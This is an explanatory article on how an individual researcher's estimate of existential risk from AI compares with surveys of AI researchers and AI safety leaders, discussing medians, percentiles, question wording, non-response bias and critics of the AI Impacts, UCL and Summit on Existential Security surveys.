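# Comparing a researcher's views on AI safety with those of the field

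## What does it mean for a view on AI risk to be typical?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People who work on AI disagree about how large this risk is. Many of them can give their estimate as a percentage, which they informally call their p(doom), and several teams have surveyed these estimates. A researcher can therefore use the surveys to check, to some extent, how common her view is.

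Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, and their median estimate was 5%. She is more worried than the typical respondent, but she would have been less worried than the typical attendee at a gathering of AI safety leaders in February 2026, where the median was 25%.

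Both comparisons are correct. Whether a view is typical depends on the group, the question and the date, and changing any one of these can move a 10% answer from one side of the median to the other.

### Group, question and date

Whether a view is typical can depend heavily on the comparison group. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to Harvard University in March 2026 for an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50% before the event and 70% after it. The 10% estimate that sounds worried among conference authors would have sounded relaxed in this group. However, the audience was self-selected, and the question assumed that AI development continues unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates.

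Whether a view is typical also depends on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 people how likely it is that progress in AI will wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly lasting and serious way, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another 661 people how likely it is that human inability to control advanced AI systems will cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could do this, so its probability should be no higher than the total. A researcher who answers 10% is above the median for the general question and at the median for the narrower one.

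Whether a view is typical also depends on when the field was surveyed. In the 2022 round of the survey, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity, for example through extinction. In the 2023 round, 38% did. A researcher who answered 10% both times would have been near the middle in 2022 but more clearly on the worried side in 2023. The 2023 answers are themselves three years old. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) describes leaps over the past year in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and contribution to AI research, so a researcher who compares herself with the 2023 median is seeing what her colleagues thought before those advances.

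### The candidate groups and where they overlap

A reference group is the set of people with whom one compares a view. The broadest candidate is all AI researchers, meaning anyone who publishes research on AI. Grace and colleagues reached them through the author lists of six venues, including the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A minority of these authors work on safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers made up 6.4% of the total in 2025, up from 0.5% in 2020, and ethics papers made up 6.0%.

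That 6.4% depends on Silva's definition of safety work, which covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems but leaves out general work on robustness and explanation, which other counts include. A safety paper is also weak evidence of its author's p(doom), because someone can work for years on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) without having an opinion about extinction. Of the safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 72% dealt with interpretability (how models work inside), red-teaming or alignment training. Only 28 papers out of 2,182 had control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk as their main subject.

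The risk estimates that newspapers quote from staff at the leading AI companies come from a few prominent individuals. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Even these two estimates are hard to compare, because Hubinger's is about extinction within a decade, while Amodei's covers a vaguer and perhaps much wider range of bad outcomes. Team leaders and chief executives are also not a representative sample of the engineers they work with.

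The AI safety community consists of people whose main work is reducing severe risks from advanced AI, in research, policy or field-building. It is small, with about 1,100 full-time equivalents in a 2025 count, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 were in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The count covers staff at more than a hundred organisations with a known safety programme, including university groups, company teams and government bodies, and the numbers for each are rough estimates. It misses researchers who do safety work under another label, and it probably includes some people at broad institutes who work on other topics. Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on safety at the leading companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

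AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. They publish at many of the same conferences as safety researchers but seldom co-author papers with them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Of the researchers with at least two such papers, 51% had a mixed record based on keywords in their work, though a single keyword from the other side was enough to count as mixed. The two groups therefore look more separate when measured by co-authorship than by vocabulary.

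A question about extinction may also fail to measure how worried ethics researchers are about AI. Excluding catastrophic risk, Silva found that 78% of ethics abstracts and 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups. An ethics researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may be as worried about AI as anyone, but about other harms.

Policy specialists' answers present a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* asked 111 officials, military officers and academic or technical experts about AI. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of them put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. This answer doesn't include a percentage, so it can't be compared with a 10% estimate.

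One person can belong to several of these groups. An interpretability researcher at Anthropic who publishes at NeurIPS belongs to the broad population of AI researchers, the staff of a leading AI company and the safety community. The comparison she needs depends on why she is asking. If she wants to know how conference reviewers will react to a remark about extinction, the views of safety leaders won't help her much.

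### Median, interquartile range and percentile

Ten researchers state their p(doom). In order, their answers are 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 70%.

With ten answers, the median lies halfway between the fifth and the sixth, so here it is 5%. The mean is 14%, largely because of the one person at 70%. If that person went up to 100%, the mean would rise to 17% but the median would stay at 5%. Real answers are lopsided in the same way. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the general question and found a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, and a middle 90% that runs from 0% to 70%.

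The interquartile range is the stretch that holds the central half of the answers. The lower five answers have their middle at 2% and the upper five at 15%, so the range here runs from 2% to 15%. (Statistical software uses several slightly different rules for making the cut. The choice can matter in a group of ten and hardly ever does in a group of a thousand.)

The percentile of an answer is the share of the group whose answers are lower. Six of the ten people said less than 10%, so the person who said 10% is on the 60th percentile. Ties can put the median answer below the 50th percentile. Two people gave the median answer, 5%, and only four answers are lower, so both are on the 40th percentile. Ties are also common in real surveys, because people tend to choose round numbers when they estimate probabilities.

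The same arithmetic applies to the large survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published it in a journal in October 2025, under the same title, and reported that 47% of respondents had answered 10% or more to the general question. That puts a 10% answer at the 53rd percentile. The same answer is at the 49th percentile for the wording about loss of control, and at the 59th for a version that asked only about the next 100 years. So the researcher's estimate is double the median for the general question, but only slightly more than half of respondents gave a lower one.

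### Three senses of typical

Someone who calls a view typical might mean that it is near the median, but how near it is depends on whether distance is measured in percentage points or ratios, and neither scale is obviously the right one. In percentage points, the 10% researcher is 5 away from the median of AI researchers at large (5%) and 15 away from that of the safety leaders (25%), so she is closer to the AI researchers. In ratios, her estimate is twice the first median and two-fifths of the second, so the distances are almost equal.

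In a looser sense, a view is typical if it falls within the central half of a group's answers. Grace and colleagues report an interquartile range 19 percentage points wide on the general question. The lower end must lie between 0% and the median of 5%, which puts the upper end between 19% and 24%, so 10% falls inside the range. Among the safety leaders, the central half ran from 14% to 50%, so 10% falls outside it. The drawback is that about half of any group counts as typical by definition, however much its members disagree.

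Both senses fail to describe a typical view when a group has two camps. Suppose 50 people answer 2%, 50 answer 60%, and one answers 20%. The median is 20%, a view that only one of the 101 people holds, and the central half runs from 2% to 60%, which includes everyone. The median is also unstable, since it would jump to 60% if one person moved from the low camp to the high one.

The median answer to a survey question can be one that most respondents did not choose. Grace and colleagues asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose something slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 38% something faster. The median answer was therefore the current speed, although 73% of respondents chose something else.

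In the third sense, a person is typical if she holds the group's most common combination of views on several questions. Someone can agree with the majority on each question and still not be typical in this sense. Suppose nine researchers are asked whether AI will be able to do most human work by 2035, whether the main danger is a takeover by misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals nobody intended), and whether governments should slow development down. Three say no only to the first question, three say no only to the second, and three say no only to the third. Six of the nine say yes to each question, but nobody says yes to all three. A newcomer who did would agree with the majority on every question but share her combination of views with no one.

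Real cases are less extreme, but the combination of views that outsiders consider standard may be less common than they expect. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Seven accepted the story of a misaligned takeover to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four leaned towards something quite different. Not every topic came up in every interview, so the remaining experts did not necessarily disagree. The sample also included no one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the historically influential organisation where Soares works, and people there might well have added to the number who accepted the takeover story. McLean's impression was still that the field is more divided than an outsider would infer.

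### First-order and second-order beliefs

The researcher's 10% estimate is a first-order belief, a belief about the risk itself. Her belief about what her colleagues would answer is a second-order belief. Either can be wrong while the other is right. She might think most AI researchers would say 1% and keep her estimate to herself for fear of sounding like a crank, when it is actually at the 53rd percentile. A good survey can correct that mistake directly because it records what her colleagues answer, but it can't directly show whether 10% is correct.

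People's sense of being typical involves both their own beliefs and their beliefs about what others think. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. 44% said not much, 46% a moderate amount and 10% a lot. To answer, respondents needed their own forecast, a guess at other people's forecasts, and a personal idea of who the typical AI researcher is.

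Asking a chatbot what the field thinks could easily leave someone with a false second-order belief. Kauk put the general question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. A researcher whose own estimate was 10%, and who took such an answer for the opinion of the field, would think that she was exactly average and that her colleagues nearly agreed with one another. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey "a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans".

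## What do AI researchers at large think about the risk?

Most of the evidence on what AI researchers think about existential risk comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research group, has run it four times since 2016. The 5% median for AI researchers comes from the 2023 round. Critics doubt that the people who answered resemble the people who didn't. A larger survey from University College London (UCL) also seems to contradict it, because only 3.4% of answers named existential risk as the respondent's main worry about AI.

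### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace and colleagues tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences or in one journal to take their survey. They collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Of those people, 2,778 responded in October 2023, a response rate of 15%.

A survey about extinction could easily attract people who worry about it. To limit this, Grace and colleagues described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". They paid participants $50, or an equivalent reward, for about 16 minutes' work. As a test, they had first offered the money to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group answered so much more often that the researchers extended the offer to everyone. They also sent at least four reminders.

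Each participant saw a random selection of the questions, and many questions came in several versions, also assigned at random. One extinction question has only 655 answers, though 2,778 people took the survey, because the other participants received a different version. If two groups that saw different versions give clearly different answers, the wording is the likely cause, because the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

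Few people dropped out or skipped questions. 95% of participants finished, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

### Estimates of the risk and support for safety research

Four questions mentioned extinction. In the first, all respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. Each respondent also received one of three direct questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

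| What respondents estimated | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence is extremely bad | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. So a researcher can't infer much about a colleague's p(doom) from the colleague's excitement about AI.

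Median answers to the extinction questions also differed between some groups. Academics and industry researchers both had a median of 5%, but the median was 10% for people with an undergraduate degree from Asia and 5% for those with one from North America or Europe. It was 9% for respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues point out that this last difference is hard to interpret, because thinking about a risk may raise people's estimates, but worried people may also choose to think about it more.

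Respondents agreed more about research, with 70% of the 1,329 people who received the question saying that society should prioritise AI safety research more than it currently does. The question defined this as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and its examples ranged from interpretability to policy. Someone can want more of this research without thinking extinction is at all likely.

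Support was weaker when researchers were asked about priorities within AI. Grace and colleagues showed them an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

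More than half of respondents (55%) also said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. The question didn't specify whose concerns, and respondents may well have been thinking of the general public. So a researcher's colleagues may complain about AI panic without believing that the risk is near zero.

### How wording changed the answers

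The clearest framing effects concern when AI will match humans. Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence in two forms:

- **Fixed probabilities:** In how many years will there be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of it?
- **Fixed years:** How likely is it within 10, 20 and 40 years?

A person with a settled opinion should be able to express it in either form, but the combined answers reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the first form and after 34 years in the second. About 850 people answered each form, so random variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

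Both numbers come from fitted curves rather than a simple median of the answers. Each person gave three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. With both forms of the question combined, this was 24 years away, in 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls, so some of the precision in a date like 2047 comes from the analysts' choices.

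Grace and colleagues found an even larger gap when they asked about occupations instead of tasks. A separate group of respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans. Their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks. This is strange, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task that a surgeon does, it's hard to see what else they would need to learn to do surgery. Both questions asked about feasibility rather than adoption, so slow adoption by hospitals or opposition from unions doesn't explain the difference.

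Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. One possible reason is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is the order of the questions. People in the occupations group first made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking of a job that is so hard to automate may have led them to give a later date for all jobs. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds, so it isn't specific to one sample.

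If a researcher expects human-level AI in 2060, her estimate is 13 years later than the forecast for tasks but 56 years earlier than the forecast for occupations. Whether she expects AI sooner than her colleagues do therefore depends on which question she uses for the comparison.

The answers about extinction varied less between versions, with medians of 5% or 10% in each, but the format probably affected them too. The mean chance of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, compared with a mean of 16.2% for the general extinction question. If anything, the first figure should be higher, because that question assumed that high-level machine intelligence would arrive. But it also required respondents to make five probabilities add up to 100%, which may have lowered the highest answers.

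Karger and colleagues (2023) found a more worrying result outside the survey, when they asked two groups of college graduates for the chance of an AI catastrophe in different ways. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other group's. If AI researchers reacted in the same way, the 5% median would mean very little.

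Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, responds to this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written soon after the journal version of the paper came out in October 2025. She argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Respondents who had thought hard about the subject, and had presumably come across other small probabilities while doing so, did not give lower answers. These are good reasons to doubt that the median is a rounding error. But they don't show what AI researchers would say after reading about lightning, and Grace knows of only one study that has found the effect in anyone.

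### The trend since 2012

AI Impacts has kept its survey questions almost identical from round to round, so the answers can be compared. Zhang and colleagues asked the same question about long-run outcomes in a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, so their results can be compared too.

| Year | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task | Median chance of an extremely good outcome | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Share who want more priority for safety research |
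|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 20% | 5% | 49% |
| 2019 | 524 | – | 20% | 2% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 10% | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 10% | 5% | 70% |

The median probability that researchers give to an extremely bad outcome has hardly changed. It was 2% in 2019, but a different team ran that survey, and the median was back at 5% in the next round. The median probability of an extremely good outcome halved between 2016 and 2022. Support for safety research rose over the same period, so the typical researcher seems to have become keener to reduce the risk without thinking it any larger.

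Expected dates barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 round also surveyed authors from four more venues than the 2022 round, but authors from the two original conferences gave very similar answers to the full sample, so the new venues probably don't explain the change.

Older surveys are harder to compare because their definitions differ. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who expected AI to go from high-level machine intelligence to superintelligence in less than 30 years. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 and 2023. Even before the current boom, many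 of the experts surveyed expected AI to go well beyond human level within a few decades of reaching it.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and its results may now be out. They may be in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, since none of the earlier rounds had 1,580 respondents. If so, expected dates have probably moved earlier again. A researcher should look for these results before she relies on the 2023 medians.

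Opinion about the pace of development may have moved too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). In 2023, about 35% told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The gap is large, but favouring a slowdown is not the same as feeling more optimistic about one, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researcher.

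### The dispute over who answered

Only 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey took part, so in principle the other 85% could hold any views. A reader called lilly raised this problem in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the results. According to lilly, many AI researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and their answers would have differed from those of the people who did.

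Grace's best evidence that the survey didn't mainly attract alarmed researchers comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said "a great deal". Grace also looked at those who said "a little" or "very little", meaning they had at most discussed the subject a few times. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

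This is strong evidence that committed worriers did not produce the 5% median, but weaker evidence about whether sceptics skipped the survey. Researchers who find the subject silly may also have thought little about it. If they ignored the invitation, the respondents who had thought little about the subject would be more worried than the group they represent.

Sceptics would have had to guess that the survey covered risk, though, since the invitation didn't mention it. But the invitation did link to earlier rounds, and some people will have recognised the organisers. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

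In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link for explaining why they declined, and 12 people out of tens of thousands used it. Two said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present ones. Grace thinks such objectors might conceivably make up 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts it.

Suppose they do, and that all of them would have answered 0%. They would then be about 8.5% of everyone invited. If the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be at roughly the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which according to Grace is also 5%. So many researchers answered exactly 5% that a moderate number of missing sceptics would not move the median.

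Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's sample is too junior because people with full inboxes tend to ignore the invitation. She had ignored her own because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her.

She was right that the sample underrepresents highly cited researchers. Grace and colleagues compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. But the highly cited authors who did respond gave much the same answers as participants overall. Among them, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all participants. The figure was noticeably lower, at 48%, among people with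 20 or more years in their field.

The same check found too few people from industry, too few women and slightly too few people from Asia. The shortage of industry researchers shouldn't matter much, because they had the same median as academics. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes in either direction, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so including more of them would, if anything, have raised the result.

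Mitchell also objected that the survey left out AI ethics conferences, such as FAccT. The survey later expanded from two venues to six, but none of the new ones specialises in ethics. The 5% median therefore describes authors at general AI venues. It could be accurate for them, the group the survey set out to describe, even if it is wrong for ethics researchers.

### Leading questions and funders

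Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions about extinction left out how it would happen.

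Differences between the survey's questions allow a partial test of these objections. The assumption that Dietterich disliked appears in the question about long-run outcomes but not in the three direct questions about extinction, where a larger share of respondents gave at least 10% (41–51% rather than 38%). The assumption therefore probably didn't inflate the results, although the questions differ in other ways too. On van Erven's point, one of the direct questions does name a cause, the inability of humans to control AI, and its median was 10% rather than 5%. But that cause is very broad, and a detailed scenario might well have produced lower numbers.

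Van Erven is right that the outcome is vague. Someone who answers 5% may be thinking of everyone dying, or of humans surviving with no say over their future. AI Impacts concedes this and says that some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments. Newspapers that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated what respondents had said.

The other common complaint is about the 2023 survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that has made AI one of its main existential concerns, and critics suspect that this influenced the questions. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also went to the respondents. She says it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing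 non-response bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce that bias for the funders.

Her reply doesn't rule out subtler influence, such as a shared sense of which questions are interesting. But any influence on the 2,778 respondents' answers would have to come through the choice of people or the wording of the questions, and Grace and colleagues have published the questions, the anonymised answers and an analysis plan that they registered in advance. The funding seems more likely to explain why the survey asked thousands of researchers about extinction than why half of them gave it at least a 5% chance.

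Asking researchers about extinction at all may still make them think of it. One way to avoid this is to ask what worries them and see whether they bring up extinction themselves.

### The University College London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv since 2020, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. This population is wider than the one AI Impacts surveyed, because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and 75% said their job mostly involved AI.

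The team offered no payment. They give a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, of whom 5,318 finished. The team analysed 4,260 completed surveys in which the respondent had also ticked the consent form. These respondents were about 4% of the people invited.

Each team has criticised the other's survey. AI Impacts points to the UCL survey's low response rate and says that the UCL team doesn't appear to report any efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking them for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their views are. AI Impacts is more convincing on sampling, since it paid participants, concealed the topic and checked who hadn't responded. But the UCL survey can show which risks researchers think of without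 a prompt, which a list of probability questions can't.

The UCL team reused several questions from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. The researchers were much more positive about AI than the public. Among researchers, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public, and 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28%. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, said AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives.

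The researchers and the public were closer in their views on harms. Both groups' top three, from a list of possible negative impacts, were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction. These comparisons are rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public only from Britain, although the researchers based there didn't differ much from the rest.

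Many AI researchers who are positive about AI also see danger in it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues (2025), in which 41% saw both the risks and the benefits of AI as high, compared with 21% of the public. This fits the AI Impacts results, where many of the optimists also thought there was a real chance of disaster.

The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It drew 3,718 answers. The team sorted them by hand into 51 categories and put some answers into two or three. The most common worries were:

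- malicious use (10.6%)
- misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%)
- misinformation (8.8%)
- the impact on jobs (7.1%)

Existential risk ranked sixteenth with 3.4%, just behind the opacity of AI models and just ahead of overuse. About 5% of those who considered artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The survey did not define AGI.

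O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. Answers to their question don't fully support that conclusion, because a person who names one worry may have others. Someone who fears that criminals will misuse AI, for example, may also expect superintelligence.

The ranking also depends on how the team drew the categories. An answer about AI escaping human control could go under "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) or "disempowerment" (1.0%) instead of "existential risk". Together these five categories cover up to 12% of the answers, or less if some answers fell into more than one. Merging them would put worries about advanced AI ahead of malicious use, but the shares of other worries also grow when related categories are merged. Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious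 use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also stresses how few people named extinction in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Karanam adds that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI, but still considers these fears a small part of the whole. That seems fair, even at 12%.

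### Why 5% and 3.4% do not conflict

Half of the AI Impacts respondents gave extinction or similar disempowerment a probability of at least 5%. The 3.4% is instead the share of UCL respondents whose biggest worry was existential risk.

If a hundred researchers all put the risk at 5% and all worried most about misinformation, their median answer to the AI Impacts question would be 5%, and 0% of them would name existential risk in answer to the UCL question. These answers are consistent, because a researcher may worry more about harm she can already see than about a much worse outcome she thinks will probably never happen.

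In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The next four were the manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian control (73%) and economic inequality (71%). An AI takeover was not among the top five, although the survey's median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%.

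The two surveys could only really conflict over the most worried people. Kauk's reanalysis of the AI Impacts answers implies that at least one respondent in twenty put the risk at 70% or more. People who expect AI to wipe out or disempower humanity would presumably name that as their main worry, and the 3.4% who did so in the UCL survey is slightly below one in twenty. But the wider count of up to 12% could easily include them, and the UCL survey reached a broader population, many of whom apply AI to other subjects and may rarely think about its long-term future.

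A researcher who puts the risk at 10% is not unusual among the AI Impacts respondents, about half of whom gave an estimate at least that high. But if extinction is also what worries her most about AI, she shares that main worry with only about one in thirty of the UCL respondents. At most one in eight were mainly worried about advanced AI at all.

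## What do people who work on AI safety think?

People who work on AI safety tend to put the risk well above 5%, the median for AI researchers at large. It's hard to say how far above, because the AI safety community has no equivalent of a conference author list to sample from. Its surveys have reached people who attended a particular event, worked at certain organisations or read a certain forum, so the results partly depend on which group was surveyed.

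### The Summit on Existential Security survey

The 25% median for AI safety leaders comes from a survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in work on existential risk. The organisers ran the survey in February 2026, before the event, and published the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to share them. They asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?"

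The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%, and the middle half fell between 14% and 50%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer, 5%, was the same as the median answer from AI researchers in 2023.

The question doesn't mention AI, so 25% is an estimate of existential risk from all causes. AI probably accounts for most of this group's estimate, but one respondent was mainly worried about indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war. Attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but not necessarily bad. Two attendees who expected the same future could therefore have given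 very different numbers.

The organisers also asked for the year by which there is a 50% chance of AGI. They defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopts it. The median answer was 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Of the 59 respondents, 22% gave a year no later than 2030, and 73% gave one no later than 2035. Several said they gave later dates because the definition includes physical jobs, and one would have answered one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

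These dates are much earlier than 2047, the AI Impacts forecast for machines that can do every task. Some of the gap would exist even if the two groups agreed about AI, because 90% of roles is a lower threshold than every task, and the AI Impacts respondents answered more than two years earlier. But the Summit answers are also very close together, with no attendee giving a date later than 2045.

Attendees who expected AGI sooner also tended to see more risk, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.25, which means that about 6% of the variation in risk estimates goes along with differences in expected dates. With only 59 people, even this weak link could be due to chance. A researcher who learns that a colleague expects AGI in 2030 still has little idea whether the colleague puts the risk at 15% or 60%.

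The survey's organisers asked whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to each of several areas, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Support was strongest for work on the risk of humans using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. 43 of the 59 respondents (73%) wanted more resources for it, and the mean was +0.78. Work on "better futures", which aims at a very good future rather than just a survivable one, had a mean of +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger most people associate with the field, had a mean of −0.14.

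That last average combines two groups with opposing views. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

Attendees could also choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen. The other 85% may still think it important. One respondent thought all the risk areas deserved much more support, and so scored them by how neglected they seemed.

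### Objections to the Summit survey

One commenter argued that the organisers had more or less determined the results in advance. According to the commenter, they chose people partly for their agreement with a cluster of opinion centred on effective altruism and two offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. They then gave attendees a reading list that included memos by prominent members of the cluster, some of which called for more work on human takeover, before polling them and reporting that leaders in AI safety agreed. The commenter guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

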